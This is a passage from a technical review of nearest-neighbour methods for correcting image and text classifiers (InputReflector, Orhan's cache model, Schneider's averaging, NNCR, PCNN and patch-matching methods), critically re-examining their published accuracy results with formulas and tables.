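The networks are right on 92 per cent of clean images but only 8 per cent of the distorted ones because of how the researchers made the test. For each image, they increased the distortion until the base classifier began to give a wrong answer, then used the image at that strength. In 2022 they checked by eye that every image was still recognisable. Because they set the distortion to make the base classifier fail, the gain of 34.55 points in 2021 does not predict what InputReflector would add on ordinary blurred photographs.

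This design hides most of the harm a correction can do, because the base classifier gets almost all the distorted images wrong and a correction can rarely replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose the trigger flags 7,700 of 10,000 distorted images, and the closest training image has the right label for 85 per cent of those flagged, whatever the base classifier answered.

| Base accuracy on flagged images (invented) | Repaired | Broken | Net gain |
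|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6,021 | 92 | +5,929 |
| 70% | 1,964 | 809 | +1,155 |
| 90% | 655 | 1,040 | −385 |

The net gain becomes a loss once the base classifier's accuracy exceeds 85 per cent. A classifier could easily stay above that level on images with light mist that the trigger still flags as distorted.

The test may also favour any network other than the base classifier. Each image is distorted just past the point where the base classifier fails, so another network with different weaknesses might still get it right. The researchers did not include a control for this, such as a second network of the same design trained on the same clean images from a different random start. If that network also scored well on the distorted images, part of the gain would not come from retrieving training examples.

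Another experiment in the 2022 version suggests that InputReflector does less well on other kinds of failure. Xiao and colleagues used it to compare four programs that generate inputs on which a classifier fails. The base classifiers got almost none of these inputs right. InputReflector's average accuracy ranged from 20 per cent on inputs from one program, RobOT, to 58 per cent on inputs from another, DLFuzz. For CIFAR-10 the range was 6 to 45 per cent. As in the main test, the inputs were meant to make the base classifier fail, but they were not made by blurring and zooming.

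### Retraining with the same blurred images

Unlike the base classifier, InputReflector's extra networks had blurred images in their training data. The researchers made these by blurring each training image until the base classifier failed on it, the same procedure they used for the test images. The extra networks could therefore learn from thousands of examples of the base classifier's failures under blur.

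Xiao and colleagues also tested the second network without any of the six distortions in its training data. It improved accuracy on distorted images by 47.34 per cent, presumably meaning percentage points. With blur in the training data, the complete system gained about 62 points on distorted images by the calculation above. The experiments differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that retrieval helps even without blurred training images, and that including them increases the gain considerably.

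Retraining is the fairer comparison because the retrained classifier also learned from blurred images. The results below are the published accuracies averaged over the nine combinations of network and dataset, and they again include clean images.

| Distortion | Base classifier | Retrained with blur | InputReflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 50.8% | 91.6% | 90.8% |
| Brightness | 49.5% | 79.3% | 81.4% |
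| Contrast | 49.6% | 82.4% | 83.9% |
| Zoom | 50.4% | 82.8% | 82.5% |
| Rotation | 48.2% | 71.0% | 70.8% |
| Shear | 47.3% | 71.2% | 71.1% |

InputReflector was about two points better than retraining on brightness and one and a half points better on contrast. It was slightly worse on the other four distortions, including the only one in its training data. The researchers do not consider the overall difference significant. Retraining could therefore provide almost all of the 30-point improvement over the base classifier, without an example store or a search for neighbours.

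In 2022 the researchers also trained the extra networks on both blurred and zoomed images, to see whether this would help with the other four distortions. They report an average accuracy gain of 2.48 per cent over blur alone, but their published accuracies do not show this. InputReflector's mean accuracy over all six distortions rose from 80.09 to 80.57 per cent. Its mean on the four distortions still missing from the training data (brightness, contrast, rotation and shear) fell from 76.8 to 76.0 per cent. The improvement came from zoom, where accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.4 per cent.

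The evidence is weak that a wider range of training distortions prepares the system for *new* ones. An operator who expects fog would do better to include foggy images in the training data than to rely on blur and zoom. But with those foggy images, the operator could also retrain the classifier.

These averages do not measure the advantage of leaving unflagged predictions unchanged. The example store also lets a person see which training image supplied a new label. Unlike plain retraining, the method includes an alarm for out-of-distribution inputs.

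### Adversarial training images

Xiao and colleagues base their own argument for InputReflector over retraining on *adversarial examples*, which are images with small, calculated changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Developers sometimes add these images to the training data as a defence, but this can lower accuracy on normal images. The researchers made theirs with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. The altered images made the base classifier give the wrong answer in 78.6 per cent of cases.

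They then added both blurred and adversarial images to the training data. On clean images, the retrained classifiers had a mean accuracy of 89.9 per cent, compared with 92.0 per cent for the original classifiers and 92.5 per cent for InputReflector. InputReflector therefore repaired slightly more predictions on clean images than it broke, although the number it broke cannot be determined from the average.

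Both methods did worse on clean and distorted images together than with blurred images alone. Retraining fell from 79.7 to 74.1 per cent and InputReflector from 80.1 to 75.4 per cent, so the difference between them grew from 0.4 to 1.4 points. The researchers found this difference statistically significant, with an effect size they class as small. They expect stronger adversarial examples to widen it further but did not test this.

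They believe InputReflector is tolerant because the way its training selects images filters out many adversarial examples. This is not obviously right, because training uses the hardest cases in each batch, and an adversarial image close to the wrong class seems likely to be one of them. A simpler explanation for the result on clean images is that InputReflector leaves the base classifier unchanged, so adversarial training data cannot affect the classifier's answers that InputReflector keeps.

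Either way, the argument matters only to a developer who wants adversarial examples in the training data. A developer whose problem is blurred photographs can retrain on those and leave out the adversarial examples.

### Running cost

Preparation took 42 minutes for retraining, 39.5 minutes for InputReflector and over an hour for SelfChecker. In use, the retrained classifier took 0.98 seconds, InputReflector 2.86 and SelfChecker 34.33. The 2022 version describes these as times per test image, but a second is a long time for a small network to label one thumbnail, so the ratios are probably more reliable than the absolute times.

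InputReflector is slower because it has to compute extra embeddings and search through 50,000 or 60,000 training images. The search would take longer with more training images, at least if the system still compared each new image with all of them. Larger images would not slow the search itself, because the embeddings have a fixed length. The trigger does not avoid this delay, because the system has to find the closest training image in the Siamese embedding before it can tell whether the input looks distorted.

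Later work on models that analyse computer code needs no stored training examples, because it alters the doubtful input itself. *On the Fly Input Refinement for Code Language Models* (2025) proposes detecting inputs that a model is likely to get wrong and transforming them into ones it can handle, without retraining. *On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar framework, which changes the form of the code but not its function and then runs the model again. The equivalent for the blurred van would be to sharpen the photograph and classify it again. The new label would still depend on the van in the photograph, whereas InputReflector returns the label of a training image that shows a different vehicle.

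## How are the neighbours' labels combined with the network's own answer?

InputReflector gives a distorted image the label of its closest training image and discards the base classifier's answer. Other methods use several neighbours, and many also use the classifier's own probabilities. They differ mainly in how much weight they give the neighbours, from a few per cent to 100 per cent.

### Replacing the output layer

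In *Improving Trust in Deep Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, a NASA report from around 2019, Lee, Clarke and colleagues replaced the layer that computes the class scores with a neighbour vote. Their small network classifies images from a forest trail by whether the camera points left of the trail, along it or right of it, so that a drone can steer. The images came from a hiker who wore three cameras on his head, and each image's label is the camera that took it.

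The vote uses three neighbours and *cosine distance*, which compares the directions of two embeddings u and v and ignores their lengths:

$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

If all three labels differ, the closest neighbour decides. On 5,184 test images, the vote was right 89.8 per cent of the time and the original network 89.1 per cent. The net gain was about 35 images, and results also differed slightly between training runs, so on this task the vote was about as good as the layer it replaced.

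Lee and colleagues also counted how often the three neighbours agreed. The neighbours were unanimous for 261 of the 531 images that the vote got wrong, so accepting only unanimous votes would still have let through about half the errors. The researchers conclude that agreement is not a reliable sign of a correct answer. Agreement is still informative, because by their counts unanimous votes were right 94 per cent of the time and divided votes only 58 per cent.

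The first results were almost perfect because the images had been split at random. The cameras took ten pictures a second, so nearly every test image had an almost identical frame in the training set. A new split assigned whole blocks of consecutive frames to training or testing and left a gap of 16 frames between them. Any neighbour method tested on video needs the same precaution.

*Resolve, Clear, or Defer* (2026), which deals with wildlife images, includes a neighbour vote with an acceptance check as one of its baselines. It retrieves between 5 and 11 labelled examples and computes the winning class's share of the vote. If n_c neighbours have label c, the rule is

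$$\text{accept the winning label if}\quad \frac{\max_c n_c}{k}\ge\gamma ,$$

and otherwise the image goes to a person. With γ = 0.6, seven votes out of ten would be enough and five would not.

### From distance to weight

A plain vote counts a neighbour at the edge of the group as much as one that is almost identical to the input. Most methods therefore convert distances into weights, usually with a softmax, the function that also turns class scores into probabilities. For neighbours at distances d₁ to d_k, the weight of neighbour i is

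$$a_i=\frac{\exp(-d_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp(-d_j/T)} .$$

The weights add up to one, and each class receives the total weight of the neighbours with that label. The *temperature* T sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose the neighbours are a cat at distance 1.0 and two dogs at 1.3 and 1.4. With T = 1, the dogs together have 59 per cent of the weight and the answer is "dog". With T = 0.1, the cat has 94 per cent and the answer is "cat".

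Other papers set the weights differently. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (2024) classifies ImageNet photographs by retrieval and weights each neighbour by its rank (nearest, second nearest and so on) instead of its distance. The paper reports that weighting by rank gave higher accuracy and depended less on the network and on k. *GraphNNK* (2026), which classifies graphs rather than images, fits non-negative weights so that a mixture of the neighbours approximates the input.

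### The cache model

Orhan (2018), in *A Simple Cache Model for Image Recognition*, kept the output layer and averaged its probabilities with those from an example store, which he called a cache. Every stored example contributes, so there is no k to choose. If μ_i is the embedding of stored example i, scaled to length one, and v_i is its label written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, then

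$$p_{\text{store}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_i v_i\exp\bigl(\theta\,\phi(x)^{\top}\mu_i\bigr)}{\sum_i \exp\bigl(\theta\,\phi(x)^{\top}\mu_i\bigr)},
\qquad
p(y\mid x)=(1-w)\,p_{\text{net}}(y\mid x)+w\,p_{\text{store}}(y\mid x).$$

Here θ takes the place of 1/T. With θ = 50 and embeddings of length one, an example with a similarity of 0.9 counts about 148 times as much as one with 0.8, so distant examples have little effect. The weight w (Orhan's λ) ranges from 0, which leaves the network's answer unchanged, to 1, which uses only the neighbours' labels.

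Orhan stored 90,000 training examples for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, counting altered copies, and 275,000 for ImageNet, about 22 per cent of its training set. These are some of his error rates on clean images:

| Network and dataset | Network alone | Average of both | Store alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.33% | 7.58% | 11.87% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 32.66% | 29.18% | 39.18% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | 22.62% | 21.95% | 32.74% |
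| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 30.98% | 30.42% | 41.24% |

Unlike the vote on NASA's three-class task, the store alone was clearly worse than the network, though Orhan chose the layers to suit the average of the two rather than the store alone. The average beat both, which can only happen if the two make somewhat different mistakes. Orhan's explanation is that the layers just before the output contain information about the class that the output layer does not use. When he built the store from the output layer, the gain disappeared. The gain was also smaller with the stronger network, falling from 3.5 points for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 to 0.7 for DenseNet-100.

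One of his experiments includes the control that the tests of InputReflector lacked. He took 250 CIFAR-10 images and blurred each one until a ResNet-32 changed its answer. The ResNet-32 was right on 2.8 per cent of the blurred images, and adding the store raised this to 56.0 per cent. But a separately trained ResNet-20 was right on 54.8 per cent without a store and 59.7 per cent with one. This gain of about five points is more believable because the images were not blurred to fool the ResNet-20. ImageNet-C allows a fairer comparison, since its distortions do not depend on the network under test.

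### How small a weight can change the answer

Suppose a network gives an image probabilities of 0.45 for "cat", 0.40 for "dog" and 0.15 for "fox". Of its ten nearest neighbours, two are cats, seven are dogs and one is a fox. Counting the neighbours equally, the average for different values of w is:

| Weight w on the neighbours | Cat | Dog | Fox | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.150 | cat |
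| 0.05 | 0.438 | 0.415 | 0.148 | cat |
| 0.10 | 0.425 | 0.430 | 0.145 | dog |
| 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.550 | 0.125 | dog |

The answer changes at w ≈ 0.09. In general, let m be the network's margin for its own answer over a rival class and g the neighbours' margin for the rival. The rival overtakes the network's answer when

$$w\,g>(1-w)\,m,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w>\frac{m}{m+g}.$$

Here m = 0.05 and g = 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, which gives 0.05/0.55 ≈ 0.091. The lowest weight Orhan tried was 0.1, so every setting in his search would change this prediction from cat to dog if the store gave the same 2, 7 and 1 split.

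The formula also means that a small weight can only change predictions with small margins. Since g is at most 1, a weight of 0.1 can only overturn margins below 0.11, even if all the neighbours have the same other label. An average with a small w therefore leaves confident predictions alone without a separate trigger. Correcting the van that the network classifies as "truck" with a probability of 0.97 would need a weight of almost a half, and even that would probably fail because its neighbours are probably trucks.

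The choice of k matters as much as the choice of w. Suppose the three closest neighbours of the supposed cat are cat, cat and dog, and the next two are dogs. With k = 3, the neighbours agree with the network, so no weight changes the answer. With k = 5, they favour "dog" by three votes to two, and the answer changes once w exceeds 0.2. With k = 10, it changes once w exceeds just 0.09. A developer who already knows the true label can therefore choose k and w to produce it.

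Choosing w and k by their score on the test images favours settings that happen to get the close calls right, and some of that gain won't carry over to new images. Orhan avoided this on ImageNet by splitting the 50,000 validation images in half, tuning on the first half and reporting results on the second. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026), by contrast, tries five values of k between 5 and 100 on the ImageNet validation images and reports the best accuracy on those same images. It does this to compare embeddings, but the same procedure would overstate the accuracy of a correction method.

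If the classifier will be used on distorted images, the separate tuning data should include them too. A weight on the neighbours' labels that suits sharp photographs may be too low for foggy ones, or too high if fog damages the embeddings more than the class scores.

### Averaging the network's outputs on the neighbours

The neighbours' labels need not enter the average at all. Schneider (2023), in *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors*, runs the network on the neighbours too and averages its outputs. With C(x) for the network's output on image x and x₁ to x_k for the neighbours, the combined output is

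$$(1-w)\,C(x)+\frac{w}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}C(x_i).$$

The default settings are k = 3 and w = 0.12. If the network gives a stored example of a dog 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat", that neighbour contributes to both classes. A mislabelled neighbour may do less harm than it would in a vote, because the network's output for it can favour the right class despite the wrong label.

Schneider reasons that the boundary between two classes runs through a region with few training images, so a handful of examples determines its exact position. Neighbours can smooth out the chance irregularities this causes. Deep inside a class, the neighbours' labels match the network's answer and change nothing.

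He tested small networks on clean CIFAR images, training five copies for each setting. VGG-13 alone was right on 81.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 and 50.5 per cent of CIFAR-100. The changes from those figures, in percentage points, depended heavily on the weight:

| Weight on the neighbours | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| 0.12 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| 0.24 | +1.5 | +3.1 |
| 0.48 | +0.9 | +2.0 |
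| 1.00 | −1.7 | −5.8 |

The 3.1-point gain came from the best of the six weights he tried, so a developer who must choose the weight in advance should expect somewhat less. The weight hardly mattered with ResNet-10. The gain on CIFAR-10 stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 points, and even a weight of 1 did no harm.

For VGG-13, a single neighbour worked best. On CIFAR-100 it gained 2.2 points, compared with 1.4 for eight neighbours, presumably because the farther neighbours more often belonged to another class. *Cross-modal learning for plankton recognition* (2026) instead takes a majority vote of several neighbours for robustness. The best number of neighbours depends on how densely the stored examples fill the embedding space.

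The gains almost disappeared on ImageNet, where Schneider's method, with a weight of 0.06, raised the accuracy of three ready-made networks by 0.05 to 0.10 percentage points. For ResNet-34, that is about 27 more right answers in 50,000. In a related measurement, possibly with a different weight, the method changed 1.1 per cent of ResNet-34's predictions, or about 550. If both figures describe the same corrections, the method could have made as many as 260 right answers wrong for a net gain of 27.

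Jia, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification*, found larger gains on ImageNet. They returned to averaging class probabilities with neighbour labels, weighted by distance, and tried many more embeddings. Many came from self-supervised training, in which a network learns from images without labels. Averaging added between 0.25 and 1.78 points to the baseline, a simple classifier trained on top of each fixed embedding.

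Averaging gave the largest gain with ViT-B/16, raising accuracy from 75.70 to 77.48 per cent. The neighbour vote alone scored 77.27 per cent, so most of the gain came from the baseline being less accurate than the neighbours. For a ResNet-50 trained with labels in the usual way, averaging added only 0.37 points.

Jia and colleagues also tested the average on bird species, flowers, dog breeds and car models, choosing the settings on separate validation images. Sometimes validation accuracy rose but test accuracy did not. Tuning on separate data does not prevent this, but it lets people discover it before they rely on the correction.

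### Consulting the neighbours only when the network is unsure

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, used an explicit trigger. Their rule keeps the network's answer when its confidence exceeds a threshold τ and otherwise takes the neighbours' answer:

$$\hat y=\begin{cases}\arg\max_y p_{\text{net}}(y\mid x) & \text{if } \max_y p_{\text{net}}(y\mid x)>\tau\\[2pt] \arg\max_y p_{\text{nb}}(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

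Here p_nb comes from the softmax of distances described above. The rule uses only the neighbours' labels when the network's confidence is below the threshold, and only the network's answer when it is above. Suppose τ is 0.74 and the network labels an image "cat" with a probability of 0.73. If five of its ten neighbours are dogs and four are cats, an equal vote changes the label to "dog", whereas an average with w = 0.1 would keep it as "cat". If the network's probability were 0.75, the label would stay "cat" even if all ten neighbours were dogs. An acceptance check could prevent the change to "dog" in the first case, but the rule doesn't have one.

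Rajani and colleagues tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They chose τ, k and the temperature using validation data.

| Test set | BERT | with neighbours | RoBERTa | with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, original | 75.7% | 75.8% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| SNLI, augmented | 70.5% | 71.0% | 76.8% | 77.3% |
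| ANLI | 47.2% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 47.9% |
| HANS | 52.4% | 52.4% | 59.3% | 59.6% |

The only sizeable gains came on ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models. The confidence thresholds there were 0.95 for BERT and 0.96 for RoBERTa, so the neighbours' labels replaced the model's answer even when it was only slightly uncertain. On the original SNLI pairs, the models were much more accurate, the thresholds were lower, and the neighbours made almost no difference. This fits the break-even argument for triggers, since replacing answers helps only where enough of them are wrong.

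Using neighbours left BERT's overall accuracy on HANS unchanged at 52.4 per cent. The HANS pairs are designed to defeat shortcuts such as counting shared words. On pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first, using neighbours raised accuracy from 18.2 to 24.6 per cent for one type of shortcut and from 23.3 to 25.4 per cent for another. BERT with neighbours must therefore have lost about as many right answers on the pairs where the second sentence does follow.

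*Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), which answers questions about Islam, uses a similar fallback. A language model sorts each question by type. If the model's confidence is below 0.5, or its output is unusable, the system instead compares the question with stored examples of each type. The combination sorted 90.1 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 89.3 for GPT-5 and 89.7 for Gemini without examples. There is no figure for the same system without the fallback, so the contribution of the stored examples is unknown.

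### Amazon's product categories

The largest system of this kind corrects product categories rather than images. In *NNCR*, Kuo, Chu and colleagues (2023) describe how Amazon looks for wrong entries in its catalogue, where a product may belong to many classes at once. A food item might have the entries "food: true" and "taxable: false". Errors can have legal consequences, for instance when the catalogue mislabels a face mask that is subject to a rule against price gouging.

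NNCR turns each product title into an embedding of 128 numbers and retrieves the closest products that people have already checked. It drops any neighbour beyond a fixed distance. For each class, it then makes a proposal only if all the remaining neighbours with a known entry agree. Two neighbours marked "true" and one marked "false" produce no proposal. One neighbour with a known entry counts as unanimous, however, so NNCR also computes a score,

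$$s=\sum_{i} a(d_i),$$

where a(d) is larger for closer neighbours. More neighbours and closer ones both raise the score. If the proposal differs from the current entry and s reaches a threshold, NNCR issues a "revision signal". There is no trigger based on the original classifier's confidence, so all the caution lies in the acceptance check.

Kuo and colleagues compared NNCR with a faster, approximate neighbour search on 114 million products in about 73,000 classes, hiding 30 per cent of the products' known entries. With k = 15, NNCR's precision (the share of proposals that were right) was 1.1 points higher and its recall (the share of known entries recovered) was 21.6 points higher. With k = 150, the precision advantage rose to 2.0 points but the recall advantage fell to 16.0, since a larger group is more likely to contain a neighbour that disagrees. They published only these differences,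 so the actual precision is unknown.

The next experiment used older products as the store and newer ones as the test set, which is closer to how the system works in practice. Compared with the new baseline, a setting with k = 40, recall was 8.8 points higher with k = 15 and 3.0 points higher with k = 30, and precision was 1.0 point higher with either.

For new products without checked entries, the researchers counted signals instead. NNCR produced 13.6 million with k = 15 and 16.0 million with k = 30, while the approximate search produced 5.1 million. About 34 per cent of NNCR's signals did not come from any of the other models Amazon already used. Kuo and colleagues chose k = 30, largely because it gave more of these unique signals, although k = 15 had recovered more known entries.

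A signal is a proposed change, and none of these counts records whether the change was right. Kuo and colleagues write that NNCR "can uniquely revise a significant number of classifications correctly", but the live figures show only that it proposes many changes the other models do not propose. The evidence also comes from the company that built the system, and outsiders cannot examine the data. It does show that a neighbour search can run at this scale, since the search with k = 30 took about three and a half hours on each machine.

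## Does comparing the images directly work better than a neighbour vote?

A neighbour vote compares whole photographs through their embeddings, so a shared background of blue sky may affect the distance much more than a detail that separates two species of bird. Some methods therefore compare the input image with each retrieved image in detail. On most test sets where researchers tried both, this worked at least slightly better than a vote. But on ordinary photographs, it beat the base classifier only when the researchers trained an extra network to make the comparison.

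### PCNN

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, added such a network to classifiers whose weights they left fixed. The name stands for "probable-class nearest neighbours". The base classifier lists its ten most probable classes, and the method retrieves the closest training image from each. The added network, the *comparator*, looks at the input beside one retrieved image and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the two are to show the same class. The method multiplies this score by the base classifier's probability and picks the class with the largest product. If S is the comparator and x_c the closest training image of class c,

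$$\hat y=\arg\max_{c\,\in\,\text{top }10}\; p_{\text{net}}(c\mid x)\,S(x,x_c).$$

The ten retrieved images always come from ten different classes, unlike the neighbours in a vote. If the blurred van's nearest neighbours are all trucks, PCNN still retrieves the closest car, as long as "car" is among the ten most probable classes.

That condition usually holds. The most accurate ResNet-50 for birds ranked the correct species first for 85.9 per cent of test images, in the top two for 93.1 per cent and in the top ten for 98.6 per cent. Reordering the top ten could therefore, in principle, correct about 90 per cent of the errors. PCNN has no trigger or acceptance check, so every prediction goes through the comparator.

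### One prediction re-ranked

*Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy*, a set of 2025 conference slides by Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, includes a photograph of an Elegant Tern that the base classifier mistook for a Caspian Tern, a similar seabird.

| Class | Base classifier's probability | Comparator's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspian Tern | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
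| Elegant Tern | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Least Tern | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Forster's Tern | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Arctic Tern | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The Elegant Tern wins because its score is three times the Caspian Tern's, while its probability is only about half as large. In general, a rival class overtakes the base classifier's answer when

$$\frac{S_{\text{rival}}}{S_{\text{answer}}}>\frac{p_{\text{answer}}}{p_{\text{rival}}}.$$

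Multiplying the classifier's probabilities by the comparator's scores can overturn a prediction with a large margin, which an average with a small weight on the neighbours cannot do. A score near zero makes the product small even when the probability is high. In one of the published car examples, the base classifier gave 0.89 to an Aston Martin and 0.05 to the correct answer, a Ferrari. The comparator gave them 0.00 and 0.99, so the Ferrari moved to first place.

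The same property means the comparator can overturn correct answers that the base classifier gave with confidence. When the comparator wrongly rejected a correct bird label, it was 87 per cent confident on average, which corresponds to a score of about 0.13. A label with a probability of 0.90 would still win at that score, because the product is 0.117 and the probabilities of all the other classes add up to only 0.10. But a score of 0.01 would reduce the product to 0.009, and a rival with a probability of 0.02 could then win.

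### How the comparator learns

The comparator starts with a copy of the base classifier's feature layers, which divide each image into a grid of 49 patches and compute an embedding for each patch. Further layers relate the patches to one another, within each image and between the two images, and a small network turns the result into a score. Training also adjusts the copied layers, but not the originals in the base classifier.

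Nguyen and colleagues built the training pairs from the classifier's own training images. For each image, they took the ten closest images of the same class as matching pairs. They then ran the base classifier on the image, listed its ten most probable classes, left out the correct one and took the closest image from each of the other nine as non-matching pairs. That makes 19 pairs per image, or 113,886 pairs from 5,994 bird photographs. With y = 1 for a matching pair and 0 for a non-matching one, the loss for a pair is

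$$L=-\,y\ln S-(1-y)\ln(1-S).$$

If the comparator gives two different species a score of 0.9, the loss is 2.30. At a score of 0.1 it is only 0.11.

PCNN's accuracy on birds was 88.59 per cent when its non-matching training pairs came from species the base classifier ranked as likely, but 86.55 per cent when they came from random species. Random pairs are less useful because learning to tell a tern from a hummingbird gives little help in telling two species of tern apart. The base classifier alone scored 85.83 per cent, so about three-quarters of PCNN's gain depended on the choice of non-matching pairs.

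The comparator judged 87.5 per cent of test pairs correctly with three probable classes, 94.4 per cent with ten, and 94.6 per cent with fifteen. The researchers chose ten using the test images, which favours that setting, but the small difference between ten and fifteen suggests this did little harm.

### Results on birds, cars and dogs

The researchers tested PCNN on three photo collections in which many classes look alike: CUB-200 (200 species of bird), Cars-196 (196 models of car) and Dogs-120 (120 breeds of dog). They trained a separate comparator for each of ten base classifiers. "Comparator alone" in the table means choosing among the ten classes using the comparator's scores, without the base classifier's probabilities.

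| Test set and base classifier | Base classifier | Comparator alone | PCNN | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist | 85.83% | 87.72% | 88.59% | 2.76 |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 60.22% | 66.78% | 71.09% | 10.87 |
| Birds, ResNet-34 | 62.81% | 71.92% | 74.59% | 11.78 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 62.98% | 71.63% | 74.46% | 11.48 |
| Cars, ResNet-18 | 86.17% | 85.70% | 88.27% | 2.10 |
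| Cars, ResNet-34 | 82.99% | 83.57% | 86.02% | 3.03 |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 89.73% | 89.90% | 91.06% | 1.33 |
| Dogs, ResNet-18 | 78.75% | 75.34% | 79.58% | 0.83 |
| Dogs, ResNet-34 | 82.58% | 80.82% | 83.62% | 1.04 |
| Dogs, ResNet-50 | 85.82% | 83.39% | 86.31% | 0.49 |

PCNN improved all ten classifiers. The gain of 2.76 points on birds means about 160 more correct answers out of 5,794, and the gain of 0.49 points on dogs means about 42 more out of 8,580. Three training runs with different random starts gave bird accuracies between 88.42 and 88.82 per cent and dog accuracies between 86.27 and 86.33 per cent, so random variation between runs does not explain either gain. The gains are net figures, so they don't show how many correct answers PCNN changed to wrong ones.

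Weaker classifiers mostly gained more, but the subject of the photographs also mattered. ResNet-18 was less accurate on dogs than any of the classifiers were on cars, yet it gained less than any of them. The researchers describe the dog photographs as the noisiest of the three sets. On dogs, using the comparator alone lowered every classifier's accuracy by 1.8 to 3.4 points. Accuracy rose slightly only when the comparator's output was multiplied by the base classifier's probabilities.

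None of these experiments used blurred or foggy images. The comparator may have difficulty with them, since the pairs it wrongly rejected often differed in lighting or viewing angle. A dark photograph might therefore get a low score when compared with an image of its own class. The label would stay the same if darkness lowered all ten scores by the same factor, but it could change if the right class's score fell by more than a rival's. Some of the comparator's other apparent errors come from Cars-196 itself, which contains identical photographs with different labels.

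### Using the comparator with another classifier

Training a new comparator for each classifier takes extra work, so Nguyen and colleagues also reused the one they had trained with the iNaturalist-pretrained ResNet-50 with five other bird classifiers. This produced their largest gain, 23.38 points.

| Bird classifier | Alone | Comparator alone | PCNN | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 60.22% | 84.38% | 83.60% | 23.38 |
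| ResNet-34 | 62.81% | 84.74% | 83.83% | 21.02 |
| ResNet-50 | 62.98% | 84.52% | 83.62% | 20.64 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.40% | 87.66% | 88.45% | 6.05 |
| NTS-Net | 87.04% | 87.94% | 87.14% | 0.10 |

The largest gain came from correcting ResNet-18, which had been wrong on about 40 per cent of the birds. Correction raised its accuracy to 83.60 per cent, but the classifier that supplied the comparator's feature layers scored 85.83 per cent on its own. Someone who had that classifier could have used it instead of the corrected ResNet-18 and got more right answers in about a seventh of the time.

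ResNet-18 gained 10.87 points with a comparator based on its own features. The other 12.5 points came from using a comparator with better feature layers, which had been trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of nature photographs. For the three weak classifiers, the product did slightly worse than the comparator alone because the classifiers' probabilities changed some labels back to the wrong species. The product has no adjustable weight to reduce the influence of those probabilities.

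The result for ViT-B/16 is more encouraging because the combination, at 88.45 per cent, was more accurate than both ViT-B/16 and the classifier that supplied the comparator's features. With NTS-Net, the strongest of the five classifiers, the combination classified about six more birds correctly.

### Matching patches without a trained comparator

Two earlier methods compare images patch by patch without training a network on image pairs from the task. Both come from *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022). They retrieve the 50 training images closest to the input, reorder them by how well their patches match the input's, and take a vote of the top 20. Neither method uses the base classifier's class probabilities.

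EMD-Corr orders the images by *earth mover's distance*, which treats each image as a pile of earth and finds the cheapest way to turn one pile into the other. Each of the 49 patches in an image holds a share of the earth according to its importance, which the method estimates from the patch's similarity to the other image as a whole. If d_ij is the cosine distance between patch i of the input and patch j of the candidate, the method finds the flows f_ij, the amounts to move, that minimise

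$$\sum_{i=1}^{49}\sum_{j=1}^{49} d_{ij}f_{ij}.$$

It then adds up d_ij f_ij for only the five pairs of patches with the largest flows. CHM-Corr works in the opposite order. It first uses a ready-made network for finding corresponding points in two images to match each patch of the input with a counterpart. It then drops the unimportant patches and adds up the cosine similarities of the five best remaining pairs.

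In one published example, a neighbour vote labelled an ibex "parachute" because its nearest neighbours were images of parachutes against a similar cloudy sky. CHM-Corr found images that matched the animal rather than the sky and labelled it correctly.

The researchers compared both methods with a standard ResNet-50 and with a plain vote of 20 neighbours on the same embeddings. ImageNet-ReaL uses revised labels for the ordinary ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-R contains artworks and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch black-and-white drawings. DAmageNet contains photographs altered slightly to fool classifiers. The last set adds a patch to each photograph that is meant to make ResNet-50 answer "toaster".

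| Test set | ResNet-50 | Plain vote | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.77% | 74.93% | 74.40% |
| ImageNet-ReaL | 83.04% | 82.05% | 82.32% | 81.97% |
| CUB-200 birds | 85.83% | 85.46% | 84.98% | 83.27% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.17% | 36.18% | 37.75% | 37.62% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.09% | 24.72% | 25.36% | 25.61% |
| DAmageNet | 5.93% | 7.59% | 8.16% | 8.10% |
| Adversarial Patch | 55.04% | 59.30% | 59.43% | 59.86% |

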